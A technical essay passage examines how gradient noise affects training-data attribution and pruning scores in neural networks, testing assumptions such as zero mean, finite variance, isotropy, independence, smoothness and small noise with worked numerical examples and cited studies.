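Averaging scores over several trained models reduces their noise, and Vary and colleagues could usually predict the gain from just two models. But the average converges to the formula's expected value, which may differ from the effect the user wants to measure, and more runs do not remove that difference. In the example with A and C, the TracIn score averages 1.25 over the two orders, while leaving A out raises the loss by 0.375 in both.

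Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition. Pruthi and colleagues argue that leave-one-out undervalues examples with near copies, since deleting one copy changes little even if the copies matter a lot together. TracIn instead divides the total fall in loss among the examples. By that standard, A's average share is 0.94, so the score of 1.25 is still a third too high. The remaining error comes from the first-order expansion and would shrink with smaller steps.

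A formula for the wrong optimiser has the same problem, and the inner product itself can have it too. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* that TracIn gives all parameters equal weight. In an image generator, they found that gradients from some layers predicted the effects of training data much better than others. Learning a weight for each group of parameters improved the scores, whereas more runs with equal weights would not have.

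Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, instead use averaging in the reference with which they compare attribution methods. They train a finished model further and average the results to measure its sensitivity to each example. First-order methods sometimes matched this reference well, but the match weakened as the further training continued. Influence functions were steadier but, to the surprise of Wei and colleagues, less accurate.

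The results of Vary and colleagues indicate roughly how much error remains once most of the noise is gone. On WikiText-2, EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions, scored 0.464 with ten attribution models and five retraining runs per subset. Dividing by the factor of 0.96 from the table raises this only to about 0.48. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from noise in the ten models, or from interactions between examples that no sum of scores can express. The rest is error in the formula, which more training runs would not reduce.

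## Whether real gradient noise meets the assumptions

Larger batches reduce noise at the predicted rate only if the noise behaves as the proofs assume. Fouladi and Rahmani's noise theorem for IGBO relies on most of the usual assumptions: errors with mean zero and the same finite variance in every direction, independent examples, a smooth update rule, and noise small enough for a Taylor expansion. Theorems about trained weights and training examples rely on many of the same assumptions, and real networks violate several of them.

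### Zero mean

If gradient errors have mean zero, the terms in a proof that are linear in the error average to zero. A single random batch meets this condition, but later batches in the same pass through the data do not once the earlier ones are known. The four examples used earlier have gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3. If the first batch contains 1 and 2, the next must contain 3 and 6, which average 4.5. The errors still have mean zero over all possible shuffles, but proofs about whole training runs usually need them to have mean zero given the earlier batches.

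Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, relate importance scores for pruning to the growth of the weights during training. To extend their results from infinitely small steps to stochastic gradient descent, they need the expected product of the gradients from two successive batches. They state that training samples batches without replacement, but then treat the two batches as independent, which gives ‖g‖² for a full-data gradient g. For n examples, the exact value at fixed weights is

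‖g‖² − tr(Σ)/(n − 1)

where tr(Σ), the trace of the covariance, is the sum of the gradient's variances over all weights. With 50,000 images, the correction is 2 per cent if tr(Σ) is 1,000 times ‖g‖². Late in training, g can be so small that tr(Σ) is 50,000 times ‖g‖², and the expected product is then zero.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any batch gradient above a set length, biases the gradient estimate even when batches are independent. Suppose nine examples in ten have a gradient of −1 and the tenth has 19, so the mean is 1. With a batch size of 1 and a limit of 5, the average clipped gradient is −0.4, which has the wrong sign. With a batch size of 32, fewer than one batch in a thousand exceeds the limit, and the bias almost vanishes. Privacy-preserving training clips each example's gradient before averaging, so the average stays at −0.4 for every batch size.

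Adam, the most common optimiser for large models, divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. At the first step each average contains only one gradient, so the update depends only on that gradient's sign. In the same example, 16 per cent of batches of 32 have a negative gradient, so the average first step is about 31 per cent shorter than the step from the full data.

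*On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (Oowada and Iiduka, 2026) proves that Adam can still converge under heavy-tailed noise. In their theorem, the weight on past gradients falls to zero during training, while the average of squared gradients covers an ever longer history. Most people keep both settings constant.

For IGBO, the noise theorem may describe only the optimiser's input, because the optimiser introduces bias. Fouladi and Rahmani trained the teacher network with Adam and do not name the optimiser for the students. If it was also Adam, the expected step was not −ηP, even where the theorem holds for P. Deng and colleagues found that ignoring the optimiser also causes much of the error in the scores given to training examples.

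### Finite variance

The 1/B law divides a variance by B, which is meaningless if the variance is infinite. The variance is infinite when extreme errors are common enough, for instance when the probability of an error larger than t falls as t^(−1.5). The errors still have a finite mean in that case.

A weaker premise is that the expected value of ‖e‖^p is at most σ^p for some p between 1 and 2. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, use it to analyse Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices. For errors with mean zero, they bound the expected length of a sum by a constant τ times the expected value of (Σ‖eᵢ‖^p)^(1/p). For B examples, this is at most τσB^(1/p). Dividing by B gives

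E‖average error‖ ≤ τσ · B^(1/p − 1)

For p = 2, this is the familiar 1/√B. For lower values, averaging helps much less.

| Finite moment p | Error bound falls as | Increase in batch size that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | B^(−0.50) | 4 times |
| 1.5 | B^(−0.33) | 8 times |
| 1.25 | B^(−0.20) | 32 times |
| 1.2 | B^(−0.17) | 64 times |

*Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Infinite Noise Variance* (2021) proves that, for a class of strongly convex losses, plain stochastic gradient descent converges to the minimum without clipping even when the gradient noise has infinite variance.

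### The dispute over heavy tails

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that gradient noise follows an α-stable distribution, which is Gaussian at α = 2 and has infinite variance at any lower α. They found heavy tails in every architecture and dataset they tested. A follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), acknowledged that the noise could be Gaussian at the start of training with large networks and large batches, and left the cause of the heavy tails open.

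*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) argues that fitting an α-stable distribution already assumes infinite variance. In one layer of the image classifier AlexNet, only a small part of the noise failed a test for normality. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four tail diagnostics and consistently found light tails. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* takes a position in between, arguing that bounded gradients imply a finite covariance but that the noise is generally not Gaussian.

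Varying the batch size is one way to decide between these views. Averaging α-stable errors doesn't change α, however many are averaged. So if the noise becomes Gaussian in larger batches, as *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* reports, it was not α-stable with an α below 2.

When training draws from a fixed dataset, the gradient variance is finite because there are finitely many gradients, each of them finite. But Oowada and Iiduka show that the variance can grow without limit as the dataset grows. Their example is the loss log(1 + e^(xξ)), where x is the weight and ξ is a data value from a Student's t distribution with between one and two degrees of freedom. At x = 0 the gradient is ξ/2, so its variance is a quarter of the variance of the data. With 1.5 degrees of freedom, the variance typically grows with the cube root of the number of examples, so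 a dataset a thousand times larger has about ten times the variance.

Errors with a finite variance can also behave like heavy-tailed ones at practical batch sizes. Suppose 99 per cent of gradient errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and the rest are normal with standard deviation 100. The variance is about 101, and the variance of an average over a batch of size B falls exactly as 1/B. But most batches of 32 contain no large error, so the typical error, measured by the geometric mean of its size, is much smaller than the standard deviation and shrinks at a different rate. Averaging 100 examples reduces the typical error only to 0.46 of its value for one example, whereas it would fall to 0.1 if all the errors came from a single normal distribution.

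A common method of estimating α compares the typical size of single errors with that of sums of K errors, since α-stable sums grow as K^(1/α). This mixture has finite variance, so the correct value is 2, but the method gives α ≈ 1.20 for K = 100 and 1.34 for K = 10,000. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that averaging reduces error slowly over that range of batch sizes, but it does little to show that the variance is infinite.

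### Tails in language models

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) has the newest measurements, and reports heavy-tailed gradient noise in nanoGPT, a small language model trained on web text. It estimates the tail index with the methods of Şimşekli and colleagues, using noise samples from different mini-batches in training runs with several optimisers.

Word frequencies may be part of the explanation. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) points out that a few tokens account for much of any text while most are rare. The input embedding of a rare token receives a gradient only from the few batches that contain it. The resulting noise resembles the mixture above more than an α-stable distribution, and repeating the estimates with larger batches would help distinguish the two.

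This dispute does not affect averages of bounded attribution scores. IGBO's relative importance scores lie in [−1, 1], so their variance is at most 1 regardless of how the parameter gradients are distributed. The dispute could affect results that average gradients or their squares. For example, Molchanov and colleagues' pruning score contains the variance σ²/B, so in the Student's t example the score would keep rising as the dataset grew.

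Trained weights can have heavy tails even when gradient noise does not, as *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* notes. For example, suppose a single weight is trained with a step size of 0.1 on batches whose curvature is 8 or 25 with equal probability. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 0.2 or −1.5. One step of each kind together multiplies the size of that distance by 0.3, so the weight usually stays close to the minimum. But the average squared multiplier is 1.145, so with any additional noise the variance of the weight grows without limit, even though the gradient at any fixed weight has a finite variance. The earlier formula for the standard deviation of an attribution between training runs has no valid answer in this case.

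### Equal variance in all directions

Assuming equal variance lets a proof replace the covariance matrix with one number, σ². The 1/B rate holds without this assumption, but σ² can be badly wrong for a particular attribution. For example, suppose the gradient errors of two weights have variances of 1.99 and 0.01, which average 1. A score that follows the first weight's error has a standard deviation of 1.41, while a score that follows the second's has a standard deviation of 0.1.

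Fouladi and Rahmani's own experiment probably violates the premise. They generated features in blocks, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, and trained linear students. The gradient of a linear model's squared error is proportional to the prediction error times the input, so correlated inputs produce correlated gradient noise. Suppose two neighbouring features have mean zero and unit variance, and the prediction errors are unrelated to the inputs. The noise variance is then four times as large along the sum of the two weights as along their difference (1.6 against 0.4).

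The number of weights matters as well as the differences between them. Suppose a model has a billion weights, each with a gradient error of standard deviation 0.0001. The variance per weight is only 10⁻⁸, but the expected squared length of the whole error is 10. If the full gradient has length 1, the noise is about three times as long. A bias of exactly σ² in every coordinate would have a total length of only 0.0003. But the remainder in the proof of IGBO's theorem is of order ‖e‖², which is 10 here, and how much of it becomes bias depends entirely on the details of the update rule.

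How strongly an error depends on dimension varies with the norm used to measure it. For the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), Zhang and Lin's factor τ does not depend on the matrix's size. For the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), τ grows as the smaller side of the matrix to the power 1 − 1/p, which gives 32 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and p = 2. They also prove that, when the larger side is big enough, every method that uses only stochastic gradients needs a number of gradients proportional to the smaller side in the worst case, so better proofs cannot remove the dependence on dimension in that setting.

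### Related examples

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances only if the examples are uncorrelated. Suppose a batch consists of G groups of m related examples, and two examples from the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of the batch mean is then

s²/(Gm) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Language models train on groups of related examples, because every token in a sequence comes from the same text. Zhang and Lin's language-model experiments used sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the gradients of any two tokens in a sequence had a correlation of only 0.01, the variance would be 21 times as high as with independent tokens, and each sequence would be equivalent to about 95 independent tokens. Doubling the number of sequences would halve the variance, but doubling their length would lower it by only 2 per cent. In real text, the correlation probably fades with distance, so longer sequences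 would help somewhat more. B in the 1/B law should therefore be the number of texts rather than the number of tokens.

Related examples do less harm if training draws them separately. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, ten from each of 100 patients, and picks scans at random with replacement. The draws are independent given the archive, even when two of them show the same patient, so the 1/B law holds for the archive's average. But if scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 scans estimate the average over future patients only about as precisely as 182 independent scans would. A bootstrap should resample patients, because resampling scans would make the ranking look too certain. Reusing the same validation points in many batches, as IGBO's graph construction does, also overstates certainty.

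### Batch normalisation

Some networks make the examples in a batch depend on each other even if they are drawn independently. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean from each unit's value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch of two, the larger value becomes 1 and the smaller becomes −1. If the examples are patients, a patient with a value of 3 gets 1 when paired with a patient with 2, but −1 when paired with a patient with 4. A small change in the patient's value doesn't change the normalised value, so the input gradient is zero.

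For a batch of size B with standard deviation s, the derivative of a normalised value z with respect to its own input is

(1/s) · (1 − 1/B − z²/B)

With B = 32 and z = 2, the factor in brackets is 0.84, so the input gradient is 16 per cent smaller than it would be with a fixed mean and standard deviation. Each output also has a gradient with respect to the other patients' features.

With batch normalisation, a batch gradient is no longer an average of B separate gradients, and its expected value depends on B. The zero-mean and independence assumptions therefore both fail. TracIn is also no longer well defined, because no example has its own gradient. Evaluation mode solves the problem for attributions computed after training, because it uses stored statistics instead of the batch's. An attribution loss like IGBO's needs attributions during training, so the user must choose which mode to compute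 them in. Most language models avoid the issue because they normalise within each token.

### Smoothness

Smoothness limits how fast a gradient can change, so a small error in the weights can only cause a small error in the attribution. ReLU networks are not smooth, because their input gradient is constant within regions and jumps at the borders. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute f(x) = |wx − 1|. At x = 2, reducing w from 0.501 to 0.499 leaves the output at 0.002 but changes the input gradient from 0.501 to −0.499, which reverses the sign of the attribution.

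In the earlier one-weight model, training with batches of 32 gave the weight w a standard deviation of 0.041. If w averages 0.5, the attribution is positive in half of all training runs and negative in the other half, whatever the batch size. If w averages 0.55, the sign is wrong in about 11 per cent of runs with batches of 32 and 0.7 per cent with batches of 128. The probability of a sign flip therefore depends on how far the average is from 0.5, much as the reliability of a ranking depends on the margin.

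Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives −0.998 for both weights because, by completeness, a single feature's score equals the change in output. With several features, the scores can still jump, but only if part of the integration path runs exactly along a border.

Smooth activation functions formally satisfy the premise, as Ye and Farnia's bound for ordinary training requires, but they help only if the gradient changes slowly enough. For example, log(1 + e^(kz))/k is a smooth version of ReLU whose derivative changes at a rate of up to k/4. At k = 1,000 this maximum is 250, and the two attributions above still have opposite signs.

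Oowada and Iiduka weaken the premise to Hölder smoothness, which requires only that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖^h

for some h between 0 and 1. Ordinary smoothness is the case h = 1. Their theorem for heavy-tailed noise also requires 1 + h ≤ p, which excludes infinite variance when h = 1. This limitation is milder than it looks: if the gradient never exceeds a fixed length, an ordinarily smooth function also satisfies the condition for every smaller h.

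However, the proven rate is very slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the expected squared gradient takes about 2,000 times as many steps when p = 1.2 and h = 0.2, compared with eight times as many when p = 2 and h = 1.

### Sharpness during training

Even in a smooth network, the curvature changes during training, so one cannot look it up beforehand. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on the full data with a constant step size η, the largest curvature of the loss usually rises to about 2/η, the stability limit given earlier, and then hovers there. Standard convergence proofs assume a step size below 2/β, where β is the largest curvature anywhere, so training often runs at or just beyond the limit of what they cover. Noise from small batches tends to keep the curvature lower, as the stricter stability limit for small batches suggests.

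Zhang and Lin's experiments provide indirect evidence on language models. They designed a version of Muon that computes each gradient at a point further along the direction of the last step, and proved that it converges faster if the curvature changes at a limited rate. The theory sets this distance to β/(1 − β) times the last step, where β here is the momentum setting, so a momentum of 0.95 gives 19 times the last step. This distance worked for small image classifiers but made training unstable for language models, where they used between 0.005 and 0.01 times the last step instead. This is possibly because the curvature changes too much over the longer distance, but they did not measure that change.

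### Small noise

A Taylor expansion around the exact gradient is informative only if the error is short compared with the gradient. The gradient noise scale expresses this comparison as a batch size:

noise scale = tr(Σ)/‖g‖²

When the batch size equals the noise scale, the expected squared error of the mini-batch gradient equals the squared length of the true gradient. In 2018, McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls during training and roughly predicts the largest batch size that still speeds up training efficiently. Useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands for ImageNet to millions for agents playing Dota 2.

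With a noise scale of 10,000 and batches of 32, the error is about 18 times as long as the gradient. The denominator in IGBO's second branch, ‖g₁‖² + tr(Σ)/B, is then more than 300 times its correct value. If the errors are independent, the projection removes on average only about 0.3 per cent of the conflict between the two gradients, not counting the effect of batches that land in the other branch. For pruning scores based on squared gradients, the same noise scale with batches of 256 means that noise accounts for 97.5 per cent of the total score if all weights have the same size.

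*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also reports that the noise in nanoGPT grew linearly with the size of the gradient. If the two were proportional, the relative error would stay the same throughout training. Zhang and Lin's noise model also includes a constant part, which dominates once the gradient is small, so the relative error rises late in training, as McCandlish and colleagues observed. In either case, σ² is not constant, and a batch size large enough early in training may be too small later.

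### Checks on a given model

A user can measure much of this without retraining. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a procedure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. At each of several checkpoints, the user freezes the weights, computes the gradient over the entire training set, and records the difference between it and each of many mini-batch gradients. Both gradients are taken before clipping or the optimiser changes them. The procedure puts the model in evaluation mode, which excludes any effect of batch normalisation or dropout, so a model that uses either needs a second measurement in training mode.

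A full gradient takes too much compute on a large pretraining dataset. The inner product of gradients from two large independent batches has expected value ‖g‖², so it can replace ‖g‖² in the noise scale.

| Premise | Check at fixed weights | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero mean | Average the optimiser's actual steps over many batches | Other stages of the run behave alike |
| Finite variance | See whether errors fall as 1/√B from 32 to 2,048 examples | The variance in the wider population |
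| Equal variance | Compare variances between layers and along chosen directions | Directions that nobody measured |
| Independence | Compare batches of related examples with shuffled ones | Links that the data do not record |
| Smoothness | Perturb the weights slightly and recompute the attribution | The limit along the whole path of training |
| Small noise | Estimate the noise scale | Its value later in training |

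Such measurements cannot check some assumptions. Oowada and Iiduka say that nobody can reliably estimate the exponent h for a real task, so they tested their condition on an artificial 500-dimensional function where they could set both h and the tails of the noise.

A similar problem makes the tails hard to check. Suppose that one example in a million has a gradient error of 10,000, while the others have a variance of 1. The rare examples raise the variance to about 101, but a sample of 10,000 examples has a 1 per cent chance of including one. In the other 99 per cent of samples, the estimated variance is about 100 times too low. Computing every training example's gradient separately would reveal these cases in the training set, but not among patients the hospital hasn't seen yet.
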